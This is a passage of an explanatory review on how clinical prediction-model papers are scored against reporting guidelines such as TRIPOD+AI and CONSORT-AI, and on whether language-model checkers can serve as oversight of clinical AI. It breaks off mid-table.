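# Automated reporting checks as oversight of clinical machine learning

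## Reporting guidelines and how adherence is scored

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates a patient's chance of having a condition now or developing one later. Researchers build them with regression, the traditional statistical approach, or with machine learning. Doctors use them to decide whether to send a patient for further tests, start a treatment or watch someone more closely. The Framingham score for heart disease and FRAX for fractures are well-known examples. Researchers publish thousands of new models a year. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) reports that at least 731 prediction model studies on covid-19 were published in the first twelve months of the pandemic.

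A reporting guideline is a consensus checklist of what a paper about a given type of study must disclose. Authors, editors and reviewers used to compare papers with these checklists by hand. Language models can now do this in minutes, which makes it feasible to check every paper and raises the question of whether such checks amount to oversight of clinical AI. A checker assesses the paper, but patients are affected by the model running in a hospital on their records. No study appears to link an automated adherence score to a model's later performance or to any harm it caused, so the answer has to come from evidence on the steps between the score and those outcomes.

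### From development to use on patients

Researchers first develop a model by choosing predictors (age, blood pressure, features of a scan) and fitting the model to the records of patients whose outcomes they already know. They then usually validate it internally, which means estimating its performance on the same population, for instance by holding back some of the records. External validation is harder because the finished model has to make predictions for patients from outside the data used to build it, such as those of another hospital or country. If it does well, researchers may try it on a small scale in a clinic, then run a randomised trial, and hospitals may adopt it.

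A model that does well at one stage may still do badly at the next. Hospitals differ in their patients and in how they record diagnoses, so a model fitted to one may do badly in another. Collins and colleagues write that "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model", and they use "evaluation" for any test of performance.

This literature often uses two measures of performance, and a small example shows why readers need both. In the example, a model predicts the risk of sepsis for five patients. It gives risks of 40% and 20% to the two patients who later develop sepsis, and 30%, 10% and 10% to the three who don't.

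The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the model ranks patients by risk. It is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, in which the patient who developed sepsis had the higher predicted risk. The model ranked five of the six pairs correctly. In the other, it gave the patient who developed sepsis a 20% risk and the patient who did not a 30% risk. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

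Calibration is the match between predicted risks and the rates that actually occur. The five predictions add up to 1.1 expected cases, and there were two, so the model underestimated risk by almost half. Now double every prediction. The total becomes 2.2, close to the truth, and the AUC stays at 0.83 because the order of the patients has not changed. If the hospital treats everyone with a risk above 50%, the original model leads to no treatment at all, and the doubled version leads to treatment for two patients, one of whom would have developed sepsis. A paper that gives only the AUC therefore leaves out something that changes care. (Five patients are far too few to judge calibration in practice. Researchers plot predicted against observed risk across a whole dataset.)

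### What the guidelines ask for

TRIPOD+AI is the current guideline for papers that develop or evaluate clinical prediction models. In April 2024 it replaced the 2015 TRIPOD checklist, which was designed mainly for regression models. Collins and colleagues started with 65 candidate items and invited statisticians, clinicians, journal editors, regulators and patients to rate them anonymously in a Delphi survey, on a scale from "can be omitted" to "essential for inclusion". The selection therefore reflects opinions about what readers need, rather than evidence that papers omitting an item describe worse models.

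The result has 27 main items, or 52 if one counts the lettered parts separately. Some apply only to development and some only to evaluation. The same group's *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) explains each one. Five of them give the flavour:

| Item | What the paper must disclose |
|---|---|
| 10, sample size | How the researchers arrived at the study size, and why it was large enough to answer the question |
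| 11, missing data | How they handled missing values, and their reasons for leaving any data out |
| 16, development versus evaluation | Differences between the two datasets in setting, eligibility criteria, outcome and predictors |
| 22, model specification | Enough of the model (formula, code or software) for others to compute predictions for new patients, and any restrictions on access |
| 23a, model performance | Performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups |

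All of these items concern disclosure, and authors can satisfy some of them by disclosing that something is absent. To satisfy item 18c, authors can either say where readers can find the study protocol or state that they did not prepare one. The same applies to study registration under item 18d. Under item 22, a company may keep its model closed for commercial reasons if the paper discloses this and gives any conditions for outside access. Authors can satisfy item 23a whether their model has an AUC of 0.55 or 0.90.

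Other guidelines cover other kinds of study. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, is for reports of clinical trials of interventions with an AI component. STARD-AI is for studies of the diagnostic accuracy of AI-based tests, and DECIDE-AI is for the first small-scale evaluations of a decision-support system in a clinic.

*The TRIPOD-LLM Statement* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2024) sets out a reporting guideline for studies of language models in medicine, with 19 main items and 50 subitems. It covers the development, tuning, prompting or evaluation of a model. Because these activities are very different, the checklist is modular, with 32 subitems that apply to every study and others that depend on the design and the task. The guideline also covers studies of automated checkers that use language models. *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025), which tested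 language models on the guideline for systematic reviews, came with a completed TRIPOD-LLM checklist that classed the study's design as evaluation and its task as classification.

### Reporting, risk of bias and performance

People who cite a high adherence score as a mark of quality usually fail to distinguish how complete the report is from how sound the study is and how well the model performs.

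Suppose a team has records for 1,000 patients, drops the 400 who lack a particular blood test, and builds a model on the remaining 600 with an AUC of 0.85. The paper states all this and gives the reason for dropping them, so its reporting of missing data is exemplary and satisfies item 11. But the study has a serious problem, because doctors order blood tests for patients they are worried about, and the 600 are likely to be sicker than the full 1,000. This problem falls under risk of bias, the chance that flaws in design or analysis distort the results. Performance is separate from both reporting and risk of bias, and the paper does not show how the model would perform on the next 1,000 patients, four in ten of whom may have no blood test.

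Conversely, a model might rank patients by risk well and be well calibrated in a hospital even if its developers published a paper with little detail about it, or no paper at all.

Researchers assess risk of bias with a separate instrument, PROBAST, which Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) updated for machine learning in *PROBAST+AI*. The updated version has 16 questions about the quality of a model's development and 18 about the risk of bias in its evaluation. Answering them requires judging whether a choice was good, whereas a reporting item only requires stating what the choice was. Several of the same people work on both the reporting and risk-of-bias instruments, and they keep the two separate. Heus, Damen and colleagues (2019), in *Uniformity in measuring adherence to reporting guidelines*, tell users to score adherence with their form and assess quality with PROBAST. Gallifant and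 colleagues likewise write that their checklist "is not a quality appraisal tool".

Full reporting still matters, as Collins and colleagues argue, because readers cannot appraise a method that the paper does not describe, and poor reporting may hide flaws that would harm patients if a hospital adopted the model. In the example above, a paper that did not mention the 400 dropped patients would have looked better than one that did. This is a good argument for treating full reporting as a precondition for judging a study. But it rests on how appraisal works and has no patient data behind it, so it does not establish whether models with fuller papers are safer.

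### Turning a checklist into a score

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence tools for automating assessments of reporting guideline adherence* that reporting guidelines list what authors should report but give no criteria for deciding whether they have reported it. Research teams have had to devise their own criteria, and most have scored only some items, so their results are hard to compare.

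*Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) provides a standard tool for assessing adherence to TRIPOD+AI. The tool divides 37 main items into 136 elements, each a single piece of information that an assessor looks for. It draws on both the guideline and the separate 13-item checklist for abstracts. It has separate forms for development studies, evaluation studies and papers that do both, so a paper is not penalized for omitting information that does not apply to it.

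The requirement for a paper's title shows how elements become a score. *Assessing adherence of prediction model reports to the TRIPOD guideline*, the official form for the 2015 checklist, divides this item into four elements. The title must say whether the study develops or validates a model, use a term such as "prediction model" or "risk score", name the target population, and name the outcome. TRIPOD+AI asks for the same information in its first item. The invented title "Development of a machine learning prediction model for 30-day readmission" reports three of the four elements. It omits the target population, so a reader cannot tell whether the patients had heart failure or hip replacements.

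The item earns 0 under all-or-nothing scoring and 3/4 under partial scoring. The 2015 form uses all-or-nothing scoring. Heus and colleagues give credit for an item only if the answer to every element is "yes" or "not applicable", though particular items have different rules. De Kanter and colleagues built the TRIPOD+AI tool by updating that form and refining its scoring rules, so all-or-nothing is very probably its default too. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, a 2026 systematic review, used all-or-nothing scoring for TRIPOD+AI items.

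The adherence score for the whole paper is then a simple fraction:

adherence score = items adhered to ÷ items applicable

On the 2015 form, a development study has up to 30 applicable items. Suppose a paper fully reports 20 of them and gives three out of four elements on each of the other ten. It would score 20/30 (67%) under all-or-nothing scoring and 27.5/30 (92%) under partial scoring. A reader shown only the first percentage would form quite a different view of the paper from a reader shown only the second. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, another 2026 review, used partial scoring, grading TRIPOD+AI items as fully, partly or not reported.

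Items also differ in how hard they are to satisfy. The abstract item on the 2015 form has twelve elements, and a paper that misses any one of them fails the item. *Artificial Intelligence in bone Metastases*, a review of 92 studies, criticizes such items for making completeness difficult to achieve. The sample size item is much easier, because the 2015 form accepts almost any explanation, including a statement that the researchers used an existing dataset. TRIPOD+AI requires a justification that the data were sufficient, so the same paper could pass the 2015 item and fail the newer one.

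The bone metastases review also criticizes the lack of agreement on how much each item matters and what score is acceptable. This seems to me the more damaging complaint for anyone hoping to use the score as a threshold.

If all items have equal weight, a paper loses as many points for omitting its funder as for omitting the model. Comparisons across checklists are also unreliable. The covid-19 review scored regression models on the 2015 TRIPOD and machine learning models on TRIPOD+AI. According to the review, the extra items in the newer list may account for some of the difference between the two groups.

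Human assessors do not always agree on the verdicts in the fraction. When three of the form's developers scored six studies in duplicate, 16 items led to disagreement or uncertainty more than once. Heus and colleagues found items with phrases such as "if relevant" the hardest to score, because the assessor first has to decide whether the item applies. They refined the wording after discussion but did not formally test reliability.

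### What an automated checker does

Software for checking adherence existed before the current language models. CONSORT-NLP, for example, combined hand-written rules with machine learning to fill in the checklist for randomised trials. According to Zeng and colleagues, developers of these earlier tools needed a large set of hand-labelled papers for each guideline, and the resulting program worked only for that guideline. A general-purpose language model needs only the text of the checklist items and some instructions, so one program can handle many checklists.

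The software first converts the paper, usually a PDF, into a form that the model can process, a step that may damage tables and figures. It also needs the supplementary files, because the expanded TRIPOD+AI checklist encourages authors to move long material, such as the full list of candidate predictors, into a supplement. A checker that receives only the main article will mark such details as missing even though the authors reported them.

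Next, the software prompts the model with a question for each item. *AutoReporter*, which is built on a language model, works this way. *RAPID* (2025), which fills in CONSORT and CONSORT-AI checklists, adds a retrieval step in which the program first searches the article for passages relevant to the item and then gives them to the model. Retrieval keeps the input short, but the model cannot use a passage that the search has missed. *RAPID* was tested against 91 trial reports annotated by hand.

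The wording of the question affects the answer. A paper can more easily pass a check for whether it reports how missing data were handled than a check for whether it reports this fully, and Zeng and colleagues note that research teams differ on which they ask. They add that a model may occasionally give different answers to the same prompt.

The model then returns a verdict, ideally with the passage that supports it. This can take little more than a file of instructions for an AI agent, such as the publicly available *tripod-check* from skills.sh. Its instructions are to read the manuscript, establish whether the study develops or evaluates a model, mark each of the 27 items as reported, partial, missing or not applicable, and quote the relevant text as evidence. An editor can use the quotation to confirm a "reported" verdict in seconds, but has to search the paper to confirm a "missing"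 one. The accuracy of the verdicts has to be measured by experiment.

Finally, the program adds up the verdicts. The "partial" category in *tripod-check* has no equivalent in the all-or-nothing rule, so anyone who converts the tool's output into a percentage must first decide how much a partial report counts. The software checks only the text of the paper. If it marks item 23a as reported, it has found a passage with performance figures and confidence intervals, but it has not recomputed them from patient data or run the model.

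## How completely published clinical AI studies report

Researchers who score clinical AI papers by hand mostly find that authors leave out a large share of the items in reporting guidelines. People who disagree about the value of automated checks accept this finding. The size of the shortfall is less certain, because average scores range from 34% to 90% across the main reviews and much of that spread comes from how the reviewers scored the papers.

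### Machine learning papers from 2018 and 2019

The usual baseline comes from Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2022), in *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning*. They searched PubMed for papers from 2018 and 2019 that used machine learning to predict a diagnosis or outcome for individual patients, screened a random sample of the results, and found 152 eligible papers. Two people scored each paper on the 2015 TRIPOD form, under the all-or-nothing rule. The median paper adhered to 38.7% of applicable items and the best to 65%. Only five papers reported following TRIPOD.

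Dhiman, Ma and colleagues found similar results for cancer research in *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods* (2021). They scored 62 oncology papers from the first eight months of 2019. The median score was 41%, and scores ranged from 10% to 67%. Papers that included an external validation scored higher than those that only developed a model (49% against 38%). The two teams shared several members and used nearly the same form, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

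In the larger review, 98% of papers reported where their data came from. Most of the missing details were ones needed to test or use the model.

Of the 116 papers to which the item on model specification applied, six (5.2%) presented the full model. Without a formula, code or working software, another hospital cannot compute predictions for its own patients, so it cannot adopt or check the model. Andaur Navarro and colleagues point out that researchers in that position will develop a new model instead of validating the old one. Complexity explains only part of why full models are missing. Logistic regression was one of the most common methods in the oncology papers, and its formula fits in a small table, yet Dhiman and colleagues found the full model in only two of the 62. One paper gave code and five linked to a web calculator.

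Even fewer papers, 3.9%, fully reported participant flow, which is how many patients went through the study and how many of them had the outcome. Readers need these numbers to work out which patients the model applies to, and a paper that omits them can hide a group like the 400 patients without a blood test in the earlier example. Only 28.9% of the papers fully reported how they handled missing data. Some machine learning methods can handle missing values by design, which may be why some authors did not mention the subject.

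Only 21.1% of papers fully defined their predictors, including how and when they were measured. If a model uses blood pressure, for example, a hospital has to know whether to enter the reading at admission or the lowest reading of the day. Only 4.6% reported whether the people assessing the predictors knew the patients' outcomes. A radiologist who knows that a patient died may read the scan differently, and the model will then look better in the paper than it does in practice, where the outcome isn't yet known.

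Sample size matters because a flexible model fitted to too few patients can fit chance patterns in the data and then predict poorly for new patients. In the larger review, 17.8% of papers explained their study size, and in the oncology review 8% did. Around 70% of the 152 papers reported a measure of how well the model ranked patients, but only 12.5% reported calibration.

Some of the low rates are less alarming than they look. Only 4.6% of papers satisfied the item on titles, but 91.4% named the outcome in the title. Most failed because the title did not say whether the study developed or validated a model. This omission makes a paper harder to find in a database but does not stop anyone from testing or using the model.

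Dhiman and colleagues warn that a model could harm patients if the paper describing it does not make clear whom the model is for or when to use it. Their reasoning is sound, but they and the other reviewers in this literature only scored papers. None of them studied the models in hospitals.

### Newer reviews of prediction models

*Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found the lowest average, 34.07% across 53 studies. The review included only studies that had developed a model and validated it both internally and externally, so the models had already made some progress toward use. None of the studies fully justified its sample size. Although the review appeared in 2026, 50 of the 53 studies date from 2020 and 2021, when researchers were publishing in a hurry, so the results reflect pandemic reporting more than current practice.

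Other reviews found much higher figures. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* (Salama, Godinich and colleagues, 2025) scored 28 studies of AI for sexual health in cancer care on TRIPOD+AI and found average adherence of 60%. None of the studies shared code, and all were at high risk of bias because of their analysis, so the higher reporting score did not mean the studies were sounder. *Using machine learning methods to predict all-cause somatic hospitalizations in adults* (Askar, Tafavvoghi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 116 studies and found a median of 77% among those it scored for reporting, but still called the reporting poor.

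Some reviewers gave ratings or counts instead of an average. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of 75 models for sepsis in intensive care, rates the reporting as good for 41 of them. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (2026) found that none of 91 studies fully met TRIPOD+AI or CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging. Compliance with newer requirements is especially poor. In *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, only one of nine studies fully reported how its authors had dealt with fairness, and two had registered a protocol.

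### Trials and studies of language models

Randomised trials get the best scores. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, assessed 65 trials from the two years after CONSORT-AI appeared and found median adherence of 90%. That figure includes 37 items that apply to any trial, and the median for the 14 items specific to AI was 86%.

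The largest recent audit, *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), found much less complete reporting. It scored 74 trial reports published up to April 2026 on the same 14 items. Nearly all the trials tested language models, for instance to inform patients or help doctors write notes. When the audit's counts are pooled, the reports satisfied about 49% of the applicable items. A smaller audit, *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (Zhong, Zhu and Huang, 2025), found an intermediate level of reporting, with 65% of applicable items adequately reported.

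Both of the larger audits found that few trials adequately reported the version of the algorithm (20% and 23%). Developers keep updating their software after a trial, so a hospital may buy a different version from the one tested, and nobody can tell whether it has if the trial report doesn't give the version number.

Readers need more details from studies of language models, because the same model may answer differently when the prompt changes, or even when it does not. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, examined 246 radiology papers published by the end of 2024. Every paper named its model, but only 27.6% gave the exact version, 41.1% printed the full prompts and 22.8% said how many times the researchers ran each query. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, which covers 23 studies,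 also reports that researchers often left out details of their prompts.

An audit of 159 medical papers used MI-CLEAR-LLM, a short checklist for studies of language models' accuracy in healthcare. Only 21 (13.2%) reported whether the test data were independent of the model's training data. This omission is serious because a model trained on the test questions may be recalling the answers.

The problem extends beyond medicine. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited evaluations of language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. Of the papers they could examine in full, 18.4% reported when the evaluation took place. Among those on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a doctor reading a paper that omits these details often cannot tell whether its results apply to the current model.

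No one seems to have done a large audit yet of adherence to STARD-AI, the reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies that use AI. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* dates the guideline to 2025, so few published papers can have used it.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

The scoring rules make it unsafe to conclude from these figures that trials are better reported than prediction studies, or that sexual health researchers write fuller papers than covid-19 researchers.

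| Review | Checklist | Treatment of partly reported or inapplicable items | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andaur Navarro and colleagues | TRIPOD (2015) | No credit for partial reporting | 38.7% (median) |
| *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* | TRIPOD (2015) or TRIPOD+AI, depending on the model | No credit for partial reporting | 34.07% (mean) |
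| Askar and colleagues | TRIPOD (2015) | Half a point for partial reporting | 77% (median) |
| Martindale and colleagues | CONSORT-AI | Inapplicable items count as reported | 90% (median) |

If three of ten checklist items do not apply to a trial and the paper reports five of the other seven, the paper scores 80% when inapplicable items count as reported and 71% when reviewers leave them out. Half points can change a score further, as in the earlier example of a paper that scored either 67% or 92%.

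Assessors also differ in leniency in ways that no stated rule captures. Salama and colleagues judged that all 28 studies they reviewed satisfied the title and abstract items, even though some date from the early 2000s, long before any TRIPOD checklist existed. In the two 2019-era reviews and the covid-19 review, no paper satisfied the abstract item. The difference is much more likely to come from more lenient assessment than from perfect abstracts in this small field.

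The same difficulty arises within the covid-19 review because it used two checklists. The 31 regression studies averaged 38.11% on the older one, and the 22 machine learning studies averaged 28.37% on TRIPOD+AI. Some of the paired items differ by far more than ten points. For example, 96.8% of the regression studies satisfied the older checklist's item on interpreting the results, but no machine learning study satisfied the TRIPOD+AI version. The machine learning researchers surely interpreted their results, but the TRIPOD+AI item also requires a discussion of fairness, which researchers writing in 2020 had little reason to include. The item on data sources shows a similar drop, from 90.3% to 22.7%, and TRIPOD+AI again requires more, including why the researchers chose the data and how representative they are.

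The two checklists have much the same item on study limitations, and the reporting rates for it were 93.6% and 86.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The machine learning studies did better on some pairs, such as the description of participants' characteristics (63.6% against 19.4%). The reviewers advise caution about the overall comparison, though they wrote in their title that machine learning models "lag behind". They used separate checklists to avoid penalizing papers for omitting irrelevant information. But TRIPOD+AI covers both regression and machine learning, and scoring both groups on it would have shown how much of the gap was real.

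Even a shared checklist is not enough. The two large CONSORT-AI audits used the same 14 AI items, with these results:

| CONSORT-AI item | Questions asked by Ko and colleagues | Reported, Martindale and colleagues | Reported, Ko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the AI | 1 | 100% | 95% |
| Access to the AI or its code | 1 | 42% | 42% |
| Algorithm version | 6 | 20% | 23% |
| Integration into the trial setting | 2 | 98% | 28% |
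| How input data were acquired and selected | 3 | 97% | 12% |
| Handling of poor-quality input data | 8 | 63% | 0% |

Ko and colleagues split each item into one or more questions and counted it as reported only if the paper answered every applicable one. The two audits found nearly the same reporting rates for items with a single question, but mostly very different rates for items with several. The exception was algorithm version, which had low rates in both audits despite having several questions.

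Strict scoring cannot explain the whole gap, however. When Ko and colleagues gave partial credit as a check, the figure for acquiring and selecting input data rose from 12% to 46%, still less than half the figure in the other audit. The trials also differed. Many of the earlier ones tested software that reads endoscopy video or medical images, for which researchers can set a minimum image quality in advance. In a chatbot trial, the input is whatever the participant types. Ko and colleagues argue that several CONSORT-AI items therefore fit chatbot trials badly, and that the checklist omits more important details, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), which only 27% of the reports they audited disclosed. A low score can thus mean that a report left out useful information or that the checklist item did not suit the trial.

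An automated checker could apply one rule to every paper, which would remove the differences between teams of assessors. The percentage would still depend on the rule its developers chose.

### Whether reporting has improved

Teams that scored older and newer papers in the same way have found hardly any change in reporting. The averages above suggest a decline when arranged by date, but for the reasons already given, they are much weaker evidence. Andaur Navarro and colleagues cite a review of regression models published in 2014 that found 44%, the papers they reviewed from 2018 and 2019 averaged 38.7%, and the covid-19 studies averaged 34%.

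One team cited by Andaur Navarro and colleagues compared regression studies in seven leading general medical journals before and after TRIPOD appeared in 2015, and found that average adherence rose from 74% to 76%. Among AI trials, Martindale and colleagues found no significant link between publication date and adherence, but their trials spanned only two years. Ko and colleagues found no difference by year on any item between 2023 and 2026. Only ten of their 74 reports came from before 2025, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement.

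Suh and colleagues compared radiology papers published before and after TRIPOD-LLM appeared on July 25, 2024. No reporting element on their list improved significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The share of papers with full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%, while more papers gave only examples of their prompts. The later papers came out within about five months of the guideline, and most were probably finished before it appeared, so the comparison is weak evidence about the guideline's effect. It does suggest that reporting was not improving on its own as researchers gained experience with language models.

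None of these reviews compares prediction studies from before and after TRIPOD+AI appeared, so its effect on reporting is still unknown.

Authors reported following TRIPOD in about 3% of the 2018–2019 papers and 30% of the covid-19 studies, but average scores stayed in the thirties. Only seven of the 53 covid-19 studies included a completed checklist. Within a single review, papers that cite a guideline tend to score higher. In the audit by Ko and colleagues, the nine reports that cited CONSORT-AI satisfied 64.0% of applicable items, compared with 46.6% for the rest. This does not show that the guideline made the difference, because careful authors may be more likely both to cite a guideline and to report fully.

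Calibration is the only item for which the figures suggest that reporting may have improved. Checking whether a paper reports it is fairly simple, so scoring rules distort the figures less. Only 12.5% of the 2018–2019 papers reported calibration, while the 2026 sepsis review found it in 38 of 75 studies, or 51%. But Salama and colleagues found that only six of their 28 studies had tested calibration, and Askar and colleagues put the share at 24%. The sepsis figure may be higher because intensive care researchers pay more attention to calibration than others do.

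## Three views of what automated checks can do

Few researchers dispute that papers on clinical AI leave out too much, but researchers disagree about how much it would help to have software find the gaps. They take roughly three positions. The most ambitious is that automated checks can be a working layer of oversight for clinical models. A more cautious one is that checks are useful only for triage, and people must make the decisions. The third is that oversight means testing models on patients and monitoring the models in use, which no check of a paper can replace.

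Some researchers have contributed to work that supports more than one of these positions. Gary Collins led the work on TRIPOD+AI, helped build the tool for scoring papers against it, and co-wrote a warning about using checklists to measure quality. Leo Anthony Celi co-wrote both TRIPOD+AI and a review that argues for testing devices on patients. Most of the arguments appear in the introductions and discussions of papers about particular tools or datasets, and few of those papers answer the other positions directly.

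### Checks as a layer of oversight

The first position rests on four premises:

1. Nobody can appraise what a paper does not disclose.
2. Papers on clinical models often omit what an appraiser needs.
3. Manual checking takes too long to cover the literature, and software can do it quickly and cheaply.
4. Uniform scores let journals and funders monitor reporting and reward authors who comply.

The conclusion is that routine automated checks would expose badly documented models and push developers to document them better.

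No single team makes the whole argument, but Collins and colleagues supply the first premise and the best reason to think that disclosure protects patients. If developers share their model and code, other researchers can test the model on new data and look for safety problems. But most papers do not present the full model, so outsiders can rarely do this. A check for the full model would show whether independent testing is possible.

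The third premise is the usual reason for building a checker. *AutoReporter*'s developers describe manual assessment as subjective and resource-intensive, and present their tool as a step towards "scalable quality control". Zeng and colleagues add that some questions are hard to answer at scale by hand, such as whether certain journals or disciplines report worse than others.

If journals publish 5,000 prediction model papers in a year and two people each spend an hour checking every paper, the work takes 10,000 hours, or about six people working full time. In *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking*, the most expensive language model cost about 60 cents per paper on a checklist of similar length, and the slowest took under five minutes. At that price, software could check all 5,000 papers for about $3,000. A whole field could probably support six full-time staff,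 but at present the work falls on busy reviewers and editors.

The fourth premise comes from De Kanter and colleagues, who argue that scoring adherence to TRIPOD+AI uniformly makes it possible to compare fields and follow reporting over time, and gives authors an incentive to comply. Their tool is a scoring form with some automated rules, and it does not read papers. The idea of having a language model fill it in for every paper therefore combines their argument with that of the software developers.

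Tripathi, Enwerem and colleagues (2026), in *CheckSupport*, come closest to describing such checks as oversight, calling language models "infrastructure for research governance". Their program chooses and completes a checklist for a manuscript. They expect tools like it to improve adherence to guidelines, tire reviewers less and make evaluation more consistent. They suggest that researchers might eventually see guidelines more as part of doing research and less as paperwork. But they also write that such tools should not replace expert judgment.

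The timing of a check matters too. *SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM* (Jiang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking manuscripts before publication, when authors can still supply missing information. A score calculated years later can describe a field's reporting habits, but by then the researchers may have moved to other projects and lost the details.

People who develop or study reporting guidelines have raised a serious objection to the fourth premise. Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*, point out that experts design these checklists to help authors write. To serve as a measuring instrument, a checklist needs further work, including tests of whether it measures what it should and whether different assessors get the same result. They had found no checklist whose developers had done this work. They make an exception for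 TRIPOD because its developers had produced a separate scoring form.

Puljak (2019), in *Reporting checklists are used as measurement tools for assessing quality*, conceded the same point about Puljak's own study of trial abstracts. Critics had complained that the study weighted every item equally and did not report how well assessors agreed. Puljak accepted both criticisms and noted that many similar studies use checklists as measuring tools without validating them for that purpose.

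A journal that wanted to reward high scores would also need a threshold, and researchers have not agreed on one. Logullo and colleagues argue that a guideline is a minimum, so a well-reported paper should satisfy every item, but they expect almost no published paper would pass. One solution is a shorter list, since an editor could reasonably require every item on it. Morrison and Lagisz (2026), in *Ten simple rules for developing a reporting appraisal tool*, argue that authors need a comprehensive guide but appraisers need something concise and repeatable, and they propose separate tools that cover only the essential elements of a study.

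Automated scores still depend on a scoring rule, and researchers who test checkers disagree about how much judgment scoring involves. The *AutoReporter* paper calls manual assessment subjective, while *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, a 2025 study of CONSORT-AI, calls it relatively objective.

The objections weaken the case for using scores as a pass mark. They do not refute the first three premises, and an editor can use a checker to ask authors for missing details without a percentage score.

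### Checks as triage

The argument for triage starts from the claim that a checker is most useful for flagging what a paper leaves out, because omissions are central to judging bias. He, Bian and colleagues (2025) make this claim in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*, where they tested language models on reports of randomised trials. The models were good at confirming that a paper reported an item, but they missed most omissions. The researchers conclude that software can assist experts but cannot replace them.

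He and colleagues' explanation is that language models detect what is in the text, while a guideline sets out what should be there. One CONSORT item covers important changes to a trial's methods after it began. When a paper did not mention any changes, the models often marked the item as not applicable. He and colleagues counted this as an error because they considered the omission a reporting failure. Their rule is strict, and a reader might accept the "not applicable" label if the methods never changed. But some items, such as the TRIPOD+AI item on protocols, clearly require authors to report an absence.

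Kataoka and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking*. They recommend that authors, reviewers and editors use language models to help find unreported items, and they require an expert to verify the results before any editorial decision. They would also allow this use for unpublished manuscripts, provided that everyone involved discloses it, the platform is secure, and the provider does not train its models on the text.

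Supporters also think triage makes better use of scarce expertise. *AI-assisted peer review*, a 2026 narrative review, argues that software can take on compliance checks and leave reviewers more time for the science. On this view, a reviewer who doesn't have to look for the ethics statement can spend that time considering whether the model was worth building.

How well triage works depends on which verdicts the expert checks. Suppose a paper omits 15 of the 50 items on a checklist. The checker correctly flags eight and marks the other 42 as reported, including the seven omissions it missed. An editor who verifies only the flags will confirm all eight and not find the other seven. He et al. suggest letting software clear the obviously well-reported items so that experts can concentrate on the rest, but this has the same weakness if the software clears items too readily.

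If the checker quotes its evidence, the editor can also read the passages for the 42 "reported" verdicts and reject any verdict whose passage does not answer the item. This takes longer than verifying eight flags, but much less time than reading the whole paper. It gives the editor, who remains responsible for the decision, a practical way to catch the checker's most damaging errors.

There are two arguments for keeping people in charge, and better software would affect only one of them. He et al. and Kataoka et al. rely mainly on error rates, which they measured on models that companies have since replaced. If newer models detect omissions as well as experts do, that argument no longer holds. Tripathi et al. give a more lasting reason, which is that no automated system can resolve the ambiguity in a poorly reported study. If a paper does not say whether doctors knew the model's predictions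 when they recorded the outcome, neither software nor an expert can find out from the text, so somebody has to ask the authors and then decide whether the answer matters.

### Testing models on patients

The third view concerns what happens when a hospital uses a model. A complete paper can describe a useless or harmful model. For example, an alert might predict sepsis very accurately, but only after doctors have already started antibiotics. Its developers could report every detail of the study, and no patient would be better off. A model's performance can also change after the study described in the paper has ended. On this view, oversight that protects patients requires someone to test the model on patients, keep monitoring it and be able to withdraw it.

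Researchers who work on automated checks accept part of this. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes complete reporting as necessary but not sufficient for rigorous research.

Tinglong Dai, a professor at the Johns Hopkins Carey Business School, and a group of medical researchers have argued for testing. Nearly all AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not require a prospective study, one that follows patients forward from the start of the test. The group's paper, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), found more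 recalls among devices with no reported clinical validation. The group suggests that the FDA either require prospective evaluation or issue time-limited clearances that lapse if confirmatory data do not arrive.

Dai described a more concrete version of the proposal to MedTech Dive, a trade news site, in which the FDA might revoke a clearance after five years if the device has no public clinical data, no validation since its release and no proof that it works in practice. Dai and colleagues also suggest rewarding companies that keep collecting data on how their devices perform.

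The fullest programme comes from Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. By patient outcomes they mean things like death, serious illness and quality of life, as opposed to a model's accuracy or the time it saves staff. Their example of what can go wrong is the Epic Sepsis Model, which missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis in an external validation after hundreds of hospitals had adopted it. They propose evidence in stages:

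| Stage | Evidence required |
|---|---|
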